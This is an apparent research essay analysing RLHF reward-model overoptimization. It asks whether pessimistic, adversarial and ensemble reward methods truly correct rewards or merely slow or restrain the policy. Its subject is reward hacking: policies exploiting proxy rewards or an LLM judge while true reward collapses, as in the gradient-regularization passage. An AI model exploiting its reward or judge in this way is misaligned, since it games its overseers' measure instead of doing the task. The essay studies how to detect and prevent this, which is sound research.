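A low KL divergence in an adversarial run doesn't prove that smaller steps caused the gain, though. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) used no confidence set, but trained reward models not to give higher scores to corrupted text, such as responses with swapped tokens or irrelevant sentences. They matched the reward models' means and spreads on the initial policy's responses and divided advantages by the spread of the whole batch. Policies trained on the robust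 models still tended to have lower KL divergence per token, and a judge model preferred them. For the stronger version of the training, the judge's preference was 46.5% to 42.5% at β = 0.01 and 45.8% to 38.9% at β = 0.02.

If moving less had produced that preference, doubling β should also have helped the policy trained with the ordinary reward model. Instead, that policy's mean judge score against the untrained model fell from 0.29 to 0.21. The preference more likely arose because the robust reward was better. These runs may have ended before overoptimization became serious, and moving less could help more after that point.

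### Noisier rewards

The scores of an adversary that trains alongside the policy can jitter from step to step. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) analyzes noise under GRPO by writing the reward as a signal f plus noise of variance τ². If the noise is independent of f, the signal's part of the advantage is approximately:

(f − mean(f)) / √(Var(f) + τ²)

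When τ² equals Var(f), the signal is 1/√2, or about 0.71, of its noise-free size. The noise averages out over many samples, but the signal stays reduced. If the KL term is separate, the smaller signal has the same effect as raising β by 41%. Without the division, independent noise makes each gradient estimate less reliable but doesn't change its expected value.

Noise and shrinkage therefore restrain the policy under opposite conditions. The table gives the factor by which each one raises the effective KL coefficient.

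| How rewards become updates | All reward differences halved | Noise as large as the signal |
|---|---|---|
| KL charge inside the reward, no division | 2 | 1 |
| KL charge inside the reward, then division | 2 | 1 |
| Separate KL term, no division (Dr.GRPO) | 2 | 1 |
| Separate KL term, division within each group (GRPO) | 1 | 1.41 |

Jitter and shrinking reward differences can also combine. Suppose the adversary's jitter is a tenth of the original reward spread, which leaves 99.5% of the signal under GRPO. If the adversary then shrinks all reward differences to a tenth while the jitter stays the same, the signal drops to 71%. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* shows the extreme case, where a group with one response scoring slightly above seven equal ones gets the same advantages as a group with one right answer and seven wrong ones. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language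 Model Generations* reports that removing the divisor improved both quality and diversity with a Bradley–Terry reward model, but made little difference when rewards were sparse and noise-free.

Under GRPO, even a correct intervention by the adversary can restrain the policy incidentally. *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (2026) analyzes how one extreme reward affects the rest of its group. If seven of eight responses have rewards with a standard deviation of 1, and the adversary pushes the eighth's reward down to 10 points below their average, the group's standard deviation becomes about 3.4. Differences among the other seven then count only 29% as much as they would at a standard deviation of 1. The policy learns to avoid the bad response but learns much less about which of the others is best.

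Whether noise only delays overoptimization depends on its average. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) studies tasks with right and wrong answers and an unreliable checker. J is the share of right answers the checker accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. Under GRPO without a KL penalty, right answers have a mean advantage J/σ above wrong ones, where σ is the standard deviation of the observed reward. In their model, the policy still converges on right answers for any positive J, but later. At J = 0 it learns nothing, and below zero it converges on wrong answers. The same change appeared at J = 0 in their experiments with a 3-billion-parameter model on Python tasks.

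*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) tested a checker with J = 0.7, which accepted 10% of wrong answers and rejected 20% of right ones. For a prompt that the policy answers correctly half the time, the formula gives a gap of 1.41, compared with 2 for a perfect checker. Correcting for these error rates brought the trained models' results close to those of models trained with clean rewards.

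By the same reasoning, an adversary that only adds zero-mean noise can postpone overoptimization but can't remove its cause. A response that the reward model overrates still scores too high on average, and a long enough run will find it. (With a separate KL penalty and GRPO's division, the policy may settle closer to the reference instead, as it would under a larger β.)

But an adversary's errors may not average to zero. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) calls independent noise a strong assumption and attributes some earlier findings of robustness to supposedly noisy datasets that still contained correct annotations. In RLHF, one can check for this by averaging the adversary's score for each response over many of its updates. If the averages match the plain reward up to a common scale and offset, the adversary has added only variance, but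 if some responses score persistently lower than the rescaled reward, it has changed the objective, as pessimism does.

### Adversaries that lag behind the policy

When the adversary and the policy take turns updating, the adversary adjusts to responses from a policy that is about to change. Suppose the reward model overrates long answers and flattering ones. The policy starts to write at length, and the adversary lowers the scores of long answers. The policy then switches to flattery, and the adversary lowers the scores of flattering answers. Meanwhile, the pressure to fit the preference data brings the scores of long answers back up, so the policy returns to writing at length.

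*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025), which trains a generator against a model that scores reasoning steps, handles such rotation with an update that uses the previous gradient as well as the current one:

z_{t+1} = z_t − η(2F(z_t) − F(z_{t−1}))

Here z denotes the players' parameters, F is the gradient and η is the learning rate. If the gradient is changing direction, the formula extrapolates that change, which damps the cycle.

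Without such a correction, the policy's updates over many cycles add up to roughly one long update on the average of the adversary's past rewards, which resembles training on the mean of an ensemble. Averaging reduces errors that differ between the members, so it can reduce overoptimization, but it is not pessimistic. Suppose the adversary alternates between two reward functions. The first gives response X a reward of 4 and the second gives it −2, while both give response Y 0.5. X has the higher average reward, 1 compared with 0.5, but a pessimistic policy would choose Y because X's worst-case reward is −2.

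Training that cycles can still approach the worst-case solution. In a zero-sum game with linear payoffs, if both players' average regret goes to zero, their time-averaged strategies approach the max-min solution. In the example, an adversary that reacted quickly would stay with the second function for as long as the policy favored X, so the average reward would end up being mostly that function. The ensemble comparison fits an adversary so slow that its current reward has little to do with the current policy. But the theorem covers the average of all the policies produced during training, while RLHF developers usually deploy a single checkpoint.

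A reward model that is updated during policy training need not be pessimistic. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) alternates policy and reward-model updates under a minimax objective in which the policy is the adversary. The policy generates responses that expose the reward model's errors, and the reward model is trained to correct them. Gains from this method would come from a more accurate reward model, even though its reward changes during training much as a pessimistic one does.

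### Runs that end too soon

Slower training looks like an improvement when the experimenter stops every run after the same number of steps. Suppose gold reward follows the curve that Gao and colleagues fitted, d(a − b log d), where d is the distance from the reference policy, with a = 3 and b = 1. Gold reward then peaks at about 7.4, when d is also about 7.4. If the plain run reaches d = 15 by its last step, its gold reward has fallen to 4.4. An adversarial run that follows the same curve but covers half the distance ends at d = 7.5 with a gold reward of 7.4, which is 69% higher. Given twice as many steps, the adversarial run would also reach d = 15 and a gold reward of 4.4.

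The comparison reverses with a smaller budget. If training had stopped when the plain run reached d = 6, that run would have scored 7.2 and the slower run 5.7. Razin and colleagues found a real case in which a slow run looked worse than it was. With a perfectly accurate, low-variance reward model, gold reward rose more slowly per epoch than with less accurate models, but it reached a given level at a significantly smaller KL divergence. They also note that developers commonly train for only a few epochs.

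Comparing the best checkpoint of each run avoids the problem only if every run is long enough to pass its peak. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports peaks from runs of different lengths and also compares the runs at the same training step, but policies at the same step can still differ in their distance from the reference policy.

A longer run shows whether the adversary prevents overoptimization or only delays it. If the adversary only slows the policy along the same path, gold reward will start to fall at about the same KL divergence as in the plain run. If the adversary has corrected the reward, gold reward should keep rising or hold steady at that divergence. The experimenter should extend the adversarial run until it reaches the divergence at which the plain run declined, which takes twice the steps if the policy moves at half the speed and ten times as many if it moves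 at a tenth. If the learning rate decays to zero at the end of the budget, a longer test requires a new run with a stretched schedule. If the KL penalty has already stopped the policy from moving, more steps will change nothing, which points to a larger effective β.

### What to log

Reward spread here means the standard deviation of scores among responses to the same prompt. Both rewards should score the same responses from one checkpoint, since two policies would produce different spreads even under one reward.

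A small gradient norm (the overall size of the gradient) is also ambiguous. It may mean that the adversary has shrunk the rewards, or that the policy has not started to exploit them. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on school mathematics with a language model as the judge. The gradient norm rose as the policy began to exploit the judge and true reward collapsed, so they penalize the norm directly. Computing the gradient under both rewards at the same early checkpoint, before clipping and before Adam rescales it, distinguishes the two explanations for a small norm.

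KL per step, the divergence between successive policies, can stay at a normal level while the policy moves little from the reference, because noise and oscillation make the steps partly cancel. Rank correlation compares how the plain and adversarial rewards order responses to the same prompt, and equals 1 when the orders agree. Noise also lowers this correlation, so the experimenter should save several versions of the adversary and compute the correlation for their average score as well.

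| Cause | Reward spread | Gradient norm | KL per step | Rank correlation | Gold reward under a doubled budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform shrinkage | Lower by one factor | Lower, unless the algorithm divides by the spread | Lower, unless division or Adam hides it | Near 1 | Falls at the plain run's KL divergence, or levels off early under a KL penalty |
| Independent noise | Higher | Higher without division, similar with it | Often normal, but steps partly cancel | Below 1 for one saved adversary, near 1 for the average | Falls later, at about the same KL divergence |
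| Fewer steps | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | Near 1 | Falls as in the plain run |
| Lagging adversary | Rises and falls in cycles | Rises and falls in cycles | Normal, with reversals | Swings over time | Holds only as far as averaging removes errors |
| Pessimism | Depends on the data's coverage | No fixed pattern | No fixed pattern | Steadily below 1, lowest where preference data are thin | Holds at divergences where the plain run declines |

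## Best-of-n experiments, where training dynamics play no part

Best-of-n sampling optimizes against a reward model without training a policy. A fixed model generates n responses to a prompt, and the system returns the one the reward model scores highest. Because there is no training, the results can't be due to an adversary shrinking the gradient steps or to a run ending early. If a pessimistic reward does better than a plain one at the same n, it must be because it ranks the responses differently.

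### Only the ranking matters

For a response y, let F(y) be the probability that a random response from the fixed model scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it scores strictly lower. If no two responses tie, best-of-n returns y with probability:

π⁽ⁿ⁾(y|x) = F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ

This formula, which Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive, uses the scores only to put responses in order. Halving every score therefore changes nothing, and neither does using a different scale for each prompt. The earlier example with three responses, in which the reward model overrates C by five points, looks like this at n = 4:

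| Reward used (A, B, C) | π(A) | π(B) | π(C) | True reward | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain (0, 1, 3) | 0.130 | 0.527 | 0.344 | −0.16 | 0.52 |
| Halved (0, 0.5, 1.5) | 0.130 | 0.527 | 0.344 | −0.16 | 0.52 |
| C lowered by 4 (0, 1, −1) | 0.240 | 0.760 | 0.000 | +0.76 | 0.49 |

Halving the reward produces no gain in best-of-n sampling, whereas under a KL penalty it produced almost half of the gain that an experimenter would have credited to the adversary.

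Researchers usually plot best-of-n results against log n − (n−1)/n, a nominal KL divergence that depends only on n. At n = 4 it is 0.64, which is more than either value in the table. Beirami and colleagues prove that this formula is an upper bound and that the true divergence can be far lower. With two equally likely responses, the true divergence is at most log 2 for any n. The formula's error is at most 2n(n−1)δ, where δ is the probability of the fixed model's most likely response. If δ is one in a million, the error is below 0.01 nats at n = 64, but at n = 12,500 this limit on the error is too loose to be useful. Two reward models can therefore differ somewhat in true divergence at the same n, especially on prompts with short, predictable answers.

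Pessimism, a more accurate reward estimate, and noise can each change the ranking, so best-of-n doesn't exclude every incidental effect. If the adversary adds independent noise to each score, the system picks the response with the highest proxy score less often, much as it would with a smaller n. That can reduce the decline in gold reward at large n, but it can't raise gold reward much above the plain method's peak. An experimenter can check for this by comparing the pessimistic method with the plain one at the plain one's best n.

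The test also misses some possible effects of pessimism. It cannot detect whether a method moves the policy less on uncertain prompts, because best-of-n ignores the scale of the scores. Best-of-n also cannot move far from the fixed model. Reaching a nominal divergence of 20 nats would take about 1.3 billion samples per prompt, while unpenalized reinforcement learning can go well past 100 nats.

### An average, a minimum and a variance penalty

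Much of the later work builds on an experiment that Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) reported in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They followed the design of Gao and colleagues, with a large reward model in place of human judges, but used openly available models. The fixed model was a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, which they first fine-tuned on 10,000 demonstrations of instruction following. It generated two responses to each of 46,000 prompts. A 7-billion-parameter reward model, which the AlpacaFarm project had trained on human preferences, labelled the pairs and supplied the gold reward.

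Coste and colleagues trained proxy reward models with 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion parameters on these labels. In half of the experiments, they first reversed a random 25% of the labels, because human annotators often disagree at about that rate. Each ensemble had five models trained on the same data with different random seeds, which determined the output layer's starting weights and the order of the data. They combined the five scores using the three rules that follow from the entropic reward of Hahami and colleagues: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus λ times the variance (the variance-penalized rule), with λ = 0.5 in the main best-of-n results.

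Only the minimum and the variance-penalized rule are pessimistic. The mean does not penalize disagreement among members, so a single member that badly overrates a response still raises that response's score.

The largest n was 12,500, which corresponds to a nominal KL divergence of about 8.4 nats. Generating and scoring that many responses to each of 1,000 prompts took around 700 GPU-hours. With correct labels, all three rules raised gold reward at n = 12,500 by up to about 30% over the average single reward model, and none of them overoptimized. With a quarter of the labels reversed, the gain was up to about 75%, and the mean overoptimized while the two pessimistic rules did not.

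### How much of the gain comes from averaging

With correct labels, averaging is enough to explain the gain, since a rule with no pessimism improved results about as much as the others. The gain also can't have come mainly from preventing overoptimization, because Coste and colleagues say that overoptimization was hard to observe within their range of n unless they added label noise. The ensembles seem to have chosen better responses throughout that range, as a more accurate reward model would.

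Pessimism helps when the labels are noisy. At n = 12,500, Coste and colleagues also counted how often each ensemble's choice had a higher gold reward than a single model's choice. With the 44-million-parameter models, the mean won 57.8% of these comparisons, the minimum 58.3% and the variance-penalized rule 58.2%. Relative to an even 50%, averaging accounts for 7.8 of the variance-penalized rule's 8.2 points. For the largest models, it accounts for 22.3 of 23.8 points. Pessimism added most for the smallest and weakest reward models, where averaging accounts for 7.7 of 11.3 points.

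Win rates measure how often a method does better, not by how much, which may be why the mean could overoptimize and still win nearly as often. If the mean occasionally picked a terrible response that the pessimistic rules avoided, its average gold reward would fall more than its win rate. Pessimism plausibly helps avoid such responses, and a developer might value that more than the difference of half a percentage point in win rate would suggest.

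The 75% figure overstates what any ensemble contributes because it compares methods at n = 12,500, by which point some of the single models had passed their peaks. A developer with one reward model could have recovered part of that difference without an ensemble by using a smaller n. The single model with the highest validation loss did not overoptimize, while others with lower losses did, so a developer could not have used validation loss to identify which single model was safe at large n.

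A method can also remain stable as n grows without using an ensemble. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proposes InferenceTimePessimism, which samples from a chi-squared-regularized policy instead of always returning the top response. In ordinary best-of-n, n sets both the amount of computation and the strength of optimization. InferenceTimePessimism sets the strength of optimization with a separate coefficient, and the paper proves that the algorithm doesn't lose performance as n increases. A chi-squared penalty doesn't reorder responses, so reordering can't explain this stability.

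When all responses are equally uncertain, taking the minimum of an ensemble's scores ranks them less accurately than taking the mean. Suppose five reward models score each response with independent, normally distributed errors whose standard deviation is 1. The error of their mean score has a standard deviation of 0.45, while the error of their minimum score has a standard deviation of 0.67. The minimum is also 1.16 too low on average, but this doesn't affect the ranking if it applies equally to every response.

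Taking the minimum is useful when uncertainty differs between responses. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 for one response and 2 for another, taking the minimum lowers them by 0.58 and 2.33 on average, so the uncertain response loses 1.74 points relative to the other. A developer who cares only about average quality may still want this deduction, because a very high score is more likely to be due to error when errors are large. Suppose true rewards vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and both responses have a mean score of 3. The best estimate of true reward is then 2.86 for the response with small errors and 1.67 for the other. Pessimism can thus correct the estimates in best-of-n, where the system always picks the highest of many scores, even if the developer is not averse to risk.

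### Errors that every member shares

A disagreement penalty can work only if the ensemble members disagree about the responses they overrate. In the experiment by Coste and colleagues, all five members learned from the same reversed labels, so none of the three rules would detect a mistake that every member picked up from those labels.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested how much the diversity of an ensemble's members matters. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, differing only in the random seed, and fine-tuned each one five times on preference data from human annotators. They then compared ensembles whose members were pretrained separately with ensembles whose members shared a pretrained model. All 25 reward models at a given size were about equally accurate on held-out preferences, but they often disagreed about which output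 was best. On a summarization task, two of the largest models picked the same summary out of 64 candidates 43% of the time if they shared pretraining and 26% if they did not.

Ensembles did better when their members were more diverse. With the largest models and n = 64, summaries chosen by a single reward model beat ordinary samples 85.3% of the time, as judged by a larger reward model trained on the same preferences. Averaging five models with shared pretraining raised this to 87.3%, and averaging five with separate pretraining raised it to 90.0%. A prompted language model, which had not seen those preferences, also rated the ensembles' choices significantly higher than those of single models.

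The choice of rule mattered less. The table gives win rates for ensembles whose members were pretrained separately, at n = 64 for summaries and n = 32 for a task in which an assistant answers users.

| Task and reward-model size | Single model | Mean | Mean minus standard deviation | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 220 million | 68.5% | 72.1% | 73.1% | 72.7% |
| Summaries, 770 million | 79.2% | 85.0% | 84.7% | 84.1% |
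| Summaries, 3 billion | 85.3% | 90.0% | 89.5% | 88.3% |
| Assistant, 220 million | 72.7% | 75.2% | 74.8% | 74.1% |
| Assistant, 770 million | 75.9% | 79.2% | 77.9% | 77.6% |
| Assistant, 3 billion | 77.9% | 81.6% | 79.7% | 79.2% |

The mean beat both pessimistic rules in five of the six rows. The exception was the row for the smallest summarization models, which fits the pattern in Coste and colleagues' results that pessimism helps weak reward models most. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that high variance was a bigger problem in that setting.

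The minimum can also fail because preference data don't fix the overall level of a reward model's scores. If one member scores every response to a prompt lower than the others do, the minimum is always that member's score, and the ensemble is no better than a single model. The mean avoids this problem because adding a constant to every response's score doesn't change the ranking. To keep the levels aligned, Eisenstein and colleagues added a term to the training loss that pulls the two scores in each pair toward a sum of zero, so mismatched levels probably don't explain the minimum's weaker results.

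Reward models that were pretrained separately still shared errors. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained policies by reinforcement learning against ensembles of these models, the assistant began to format about half of its answers as lists, although only about 8% of the responses in the preference data were lists. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the source. The individual models rewarded the same habits. The researchers think that ensembles measure uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses but underestimate it far from the training data, where all members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. If all five reward models in an ensemble give long summaries higher scores, taking the lowest score still favors long summaries.

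Later work has mostly tried to reduce the compute that ensembles need. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes ensembles whose members share one network and differ only in their output layers or in small sets of added weights, as well as averaging the weights of several reward models into one. Weight averaging includes no penalty for disagreement, so any improvement from it is evidence for better estimation rather than pessimism. The shared-network designs save compute by giving up the separate pretraining that Eisenstein and colleagues found most useful.

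### PET, an adversary that needs no policy training

PET, the method of Xu and colleagues, looks for overrated responses directly instead of relying on disagreement. It fine-tunes one reward model against the best-of-n policy that this same reward model produces:

minimize over r: E[r(x, y_top) − r(x, y_ref)] + w · L(r)

Here y_top is the response that r scores highest among n samples, y_ref is a response from the reference policy, L is the loss on the preference data, and w is a weight that Xu and colleagues set to 10. The first term is the adversarial one.

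At each training step, PET samples n responses to each prompt in a batch and selects the one that the current reward model, r, scores highest. It then samples a reference response, computes the loss above, and adjusts r slightly to reduce it. Ordinary adversarial training would also have to train a policy to maximize r, but best-of-n makes this unnecessary because no other choice from the same n samples can score higher under r. PET can also hold the chosen response fixed when computing the gradient. Since that response already maximizes r among the samples, a small change in r doesn't, to first order, make a different choice any better.

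Xu and colleagues then ran best-of-n with both the fine-tuned reward model and the original. The table shows how often a judge model preferred the selected response to one written by a person.

| Reward used for selection | n = 16 | n = 32 | n = 64 | n = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic (PET) | 38.2% | 36.6% | 39.2% | 36.8% |
| Ordinary | 28.4% | 32.0% | 32.0% | 34.2% |

The paper's caption attributes these numbers to IMDB, a set of film reviews, but the text attributes them to the summarization task. The text is almost certainly right, because the 32.0% also appears among the paper's summarization results, and Xu and colleagues measured positive sentiment on IMDB, not wins against human writers.

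The ordinary reward model's win rate never falls as n grows, so this experiment shows no overoptimization for PET to prevent. PET instead improved the choice of responses at nominal divergences between 1.8 and 3.9 nats, where more optimization was still helping the ordinary model. PET at n = 16 also beat the ordinary model at n = 128, so neither a smaller n nor added noise accounts for the gain. The size of the gain is less certain, because PET's own results vary by about 2.6 points with no trend, as much as its whole lead at n = 128. Each PET result also comes from a reward model fine-tuned with that n, which makes the results hard to read as a single curve.

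Xu and colleagues report that the fine-tuned model predicts the preference data as well as the original does. Fine-tuning must therefore have changed its scores mainly in ways that the data don't contradict. This favors the pessimistic explanation, because an adversary restricted to plausible rewards should change scores in this way. But many other changes would fit the data equally well, and some would improve the ranking for reasons unrelated to worst-case reasoning.

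### What else PET may have taught the reward model

PET gives the reward model another pass through the preference data, and Xu and colleagues report no comparison with an ordinary reward model given the same extra training without the adversarial term. The learning rate was only 3 × 10⁻⁸, a hundredth of the PPO learning rate, so the extra pass may have done little by itself. The comparison would still take little compute, because it needs no sampling.

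A less obvious problem is that the two kinds of responses were sampled at different temperatures. Temperature controls how random a model's output is, and at low values the model nearly always chooses its most likely next word. Xu and colleagues sampled the n candidates at a temperature of 0.7 and the reference responses at 0.1. A reward model can therefore reduce the adversarial term by giving higher scores to predictable text, which is more common among the reference responses than among the candidates. When later used to pick from candidates sampled at 0.7, it would favor the most predictable ones. That could well raise the win rate of a small model whose less predictable summaries tend to contain mistakes.

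A preference for typical text would count as incidental regularization here, because it requires no information about where the preference data are thin. The nominal KL divergence would not reveal this preference, since it is the same whether the most typical or the strangest of 64 candidates is selected. An experimenter could test for it by replacing the top-scoring candidate in the adversarial term with a random one of the 64. This would keep the difference in temperature but remove the search for overrated responses, so if most of the gain survived, the search could not be responsible for most of it. A second test could sample both kinds of responses at a temperature of 0.7, which would remove the temperature difference but keep the search.

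Length bias is another possible explanation. The abstract of a later version of the paper, *Learning a Pessimistic Reward in RLHF*, reports that the ordinary reward model favors long responses and that PET removes most of this bias. This improves the reward in a way that ensembles would have missed, since their members all shared the bias. But the correction doesn't require an adversary. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes a method that fits a smooth curve of reward against length and subtracts it from the reward without retraining, on the assumption that true quality doesn't depend on length.

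Length can also affect the judge. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a model whose win rate on AlpacaEval, a benchmark scored by a judge model, ranged from 23% to 29% when only the instructions about response length changed, even though that version of the benchmark already corrects for length. That six-point difference is about as large as PET's average lead over the ordinary reward model, so a fair comparison would give the ordinary model the same length correction and then check that both select summaries of similar length.

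## Reinforcement learning runs compared at equal divergence

Reinforcement learning brings back the training effects that best-of-n excludes, so a policy trained against an adversary may earn a higher gold reward only because it stayed closer to the reference policy. Researchers can check for this by plotting gold reward against KL divergence from the reference policy and comparing methods at equal divergence.

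### How to read the plot

On this plot, a training run starts at the reference policy and moves right as its divergence grows, while gold reward typically rises, peaks and then falls. If an adversarial run only covers less of the plain run's curve, the plain run passed through an equally good policy earlier in training. A method that corrects the reward produces policies that earn more gold reward than the plain method's at the same divergence.

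The curve Gao and colleagues fitted, d(a − b·log d), illustrates the lift from a better proxy model that lowers b. With the values used earlier, a = 3 and b = 1, gold reward peaks at 7.4 when the KL divergence is about 55 nats. Lowering b to 0.9 raises gold reward at 55 nats to 8.9 and moves the peak to about 106 nats, where gold reward is 9.3.

Peak scores can be compared even when two runs end at different divergences. Keeping a policy closer to where it started can't raise its score above the highest point on its path. So if a researcher has tried enough penalties and checkpoints to find the plain method's peak, and a pessimistic run scores clearly above it, smaller divergence alone can't explain the improvement.

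A lifted frontier doesn't show that pessimism did the lifting, though. In the earlier three-response example, a chi-squared penalty lifted the frontier with no information about the reward model's errors. Fresh labels should lift it too. Gao and colleagues estimate that splitting training into k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, adds b·d·log k to gold reward. For b = 1 and d = 7.4, two stages would add about 5.1. (They derived this from their fitted curve, assuming that a and b stay constant and distances add up across stages.)

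### Does a KL penalty move the frontier?

Gao and colleagues varied the KL penalty while keeping the policy and the proxy model at 1.2 billion parameters each. Gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved, whatever the penalty. A higher penalty made gold reward level off earlier, which is why they compared it to early stopping.

Penalized runs had higher proxy reward at a given divergence, which makes sense because a penalized objective favors the changes that raise proxy reward most per nat of divergence. But gold reward didn't rise with it, so the additional proxy reward reflected the proxy's errors rather than better responses. Gao and colleagues therefore left the penalty out of all their other experiments.

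Lambert claims, to the contrary, that a higher penalty reduces overoptimization at a given KL divergence. This could mean that gold reward is higher at the same divergence, which contradicts what Gao and colleagues found, or that the gap between proxy and gold reward is smaller, whereas they found a larger gap. Both could still be right about their own settings. Gao and colleagues mostly used default PPO settings and warn that their result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters.

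The disagreement affects what counts as a fair baseline. If gold reward depends only on divergence, a single unpenalized run with many saved checkpoints traces the whole plain frontier, and a researcher can compare any adversarial run with the checkpoint at the same divergence. If each penalty has its own frontier, the researcher must train with several penalties and take the best gold reward at each divergence. The second procedure takes more compute but is valid in either case.

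PPO limits how much each update changes the policy, which also makes divergence from the initial policy grow much more slowly. Gao and colleagues couldn't explain why this limit seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty on that divergence. Part of the answer may be that the explicit penalty widened the gap between proxy and gold reward without lowering gold reward. An adversary that slows the policy's movement by repeatedly changing the reward probably acts more like PPO's limit than like an explicit penalty. Raising the penalty coefficient β in the run without the adversary might therefore not reproduce the adversary's effect, even at the same divergence.

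### Ensembles under PPO

Coste and colleagues repeated their ensemble experiment with PPO in place of best-of-n, training most policies for 3,000 steps. Without a KL penalty, the two pessimistic rules (the minimum and the variance-penalized mean) reduced overoptimization but didn't eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 eliminated it with no notable loss of gold reward. With a single reward model and a quarter of the labels reversed, eliminating overoptimization required a KL penalty of 0.2, and gold reward was considerably lower.

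The pessimistic runs avoided the decline and kept their gold reward, which is good evidence that pessimism doesn't work by uniform shrinkage. Uniform shrinkage only raises the effective penalty. To stop the decline, it would have to cut reward differences to about a twentieth, and the policy would then do as badly as the plain one did at a penalty of 0.2.

However, the twentyfold difference in penalty exaggerates the practical advantage. It compares the penalties that prevent any decline in gold reward, but a developer wants the highest gold reward. When Coste and colleagues chose each method's penalty by final gold reward, still with reversed labels, they used 0.01 for single reward models as well. A single-model policy that overoptimized somewhat still ended with a higher gold reward than one trained with a large penalty. A developer could also have stopped the single-model run at its peak,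 so the fairest comparison for a pessimistic run is with that peak. The paper's bar charts and win rates show results from the end of training instead.

The paper's curves plot gold reward against KL divergence, so readers can compare the methods at equal divergence wherever the curves overlap. The bar charts and win rates compare policies after a fixed number of steps, when their divergences may differ. Policies trained on the largest reward model, which had 1.3 billion parameters, improved more slowly, so Coste and colleagues doubled the number of steps to 6,000. The ensembles' lead over single models was clearer in these longer runs, which reached higher divergences.

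Judging by the win rates, pessimism seems to matter more in PPO than in best-of-n. The table shows how often each ensemble's final response had a higher gold reward than a single model's when a quarter of the labels were reversed.

| Reward-model size and rule | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| 7 million, mean | 57.7% | 50.8% |
| 7 million, variance-penalized | 61.3% | 59.0% |
| 1.3 billion, mean | 72.3% | 56.2% |
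| 1.3 billion, variance-penalized | 73.8% | 63.1% |

At both model sizes, averaging accounts for a smaller share of the variance-penalized rule's lead over a 50% win rate in PPO than in best-of-n. With the small models, the share is about two-thirds in best-of-n but only 0.8 of 9.0 points in PPO. With the large models, it drops from nearly all of the lead in best-of-n to 6.2 of 13.1 points in PPO. The exact shares are uncertain because the PPO win rates have standard deviations of 3.2 to 3.7 points across the five single models.

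One explanation is that PPO moves the policy to responses on which the ensemble members disagree more, so a penalty on disagreement has more to correct. The other is that the penalty also restrains the policy in PPO, which it can't do in best-of-n. Coste and colleagues found that, with reversed labels, the variance among members grew about 2.5-fold during training under the mean but only about 20% under the variance-penalized rule. This is weak evidence for the first explanation because the rule penalizes variance directly, and a policy that stayed near the reference for any other reason would probably also produce responses on which the members agree. Plotting variance against KL divergence would show whether the members disagreed less about the pessimistic policy's responses at the same divergence.

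Varying the KL penalty doesn't distinguish the two explanations either. The pessimistic rules' advantage over the single models was largest when the penalty was small and shrank as the penalty grew. Incidental restraint would produce this pattern because a large penalty makes further restraint redundant. A corrected reward would also produce it, because a policy close to the reference has little chance to exploit reward errors.

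Coste and colleagues also extended some runs to 10,000 steps, with a KL penalty of 0.01 and reversed labels, and gold reward under the ensembles stayed close to its best level. They conclude that ensembles remove the need for early stopping. The longer runs test this further only if the policies kept moving away from the reference during the added steps and the KL penalty had not already stopped them.

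### PET at 114 nats

The four PPO runs by Xu and colleagues can also be plotted as two curves of win rate against KL divergence, one for the ordinary reward and one for PET's pessimistic reward. Both curves start at the untrained model, which won 25.6% of comparisons with human-written summaries. With a KL penalty, the model trained on the ordinary reward won 40.2% at 9.2 nats, and the model trained on PET's reward won 36.0% at 11.6 nats. Without the penalty, the ordinary reward led to 7.2% at 192.6 nats and PET's to 40.8% at 114.0 nats.

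The two penalized runs come closest to a comparison at equal divergence, and the pessimistic reward did 4.2 points worse. PET evidently didn't improve the tradeoff between performance and divergence near 10 nats. The same runs are also evidence against the idea that PET shrinks reward differences. Both used a penalty weight of 0.05, so shrinkage should have kept PET's policy closer to the reference than the ordinary policy, but PET's policy moved slightly further away.

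Any benefit from PET in reinforcement learning must therefore lie at larger divergences. There is no ordinary run at 114 nats, but the curve from Gao and colleagues gives a rough estimate of its win rate. Fitting the curve's two constants to the ordinary runs' gains over the untrained model puts the peak win rate at about 40%, near 13 nats, and the win rate at 114 nats at about 23%. On that estimate, slightly more than half of the 33.6-point difference between the unpenalized runs came from the better reward, and the rest came from staying closer to the untrained model. The estimate is fragile because a curve with two constants can fit any two points exactly, and because Gao and colleagues fitted theirs to rewards rather than win rates.

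A second calculation makes it harder to attribute the whole difference to the pessimistic policy moving less. Gao and colleagues found that without a penalty, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, so its square root grows at a roughly steady rate. Measured by that square root, the pessimistic run moved 77% as far as the ordinary run. Moving less could explain the entire gain only if the ordinary policy was still winning about 40% of comparisons three-quarters of the way through and then collapsed. That is possible, and evaluating a checkpoint from that point in the ordinary run would show whether it happened.

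Even if PET raised the frontier at 114 nats, its policy there beat the ordinary policy at 9.2 nats by only 0.6 points. Good policies exist far from the reference, as Xu and colleagues argue, but their results don't show that these policies are much better than nearby ones. The ordinary recipe may also have done better with a different penalty weight, since the paper lists only one and describes no search over others.

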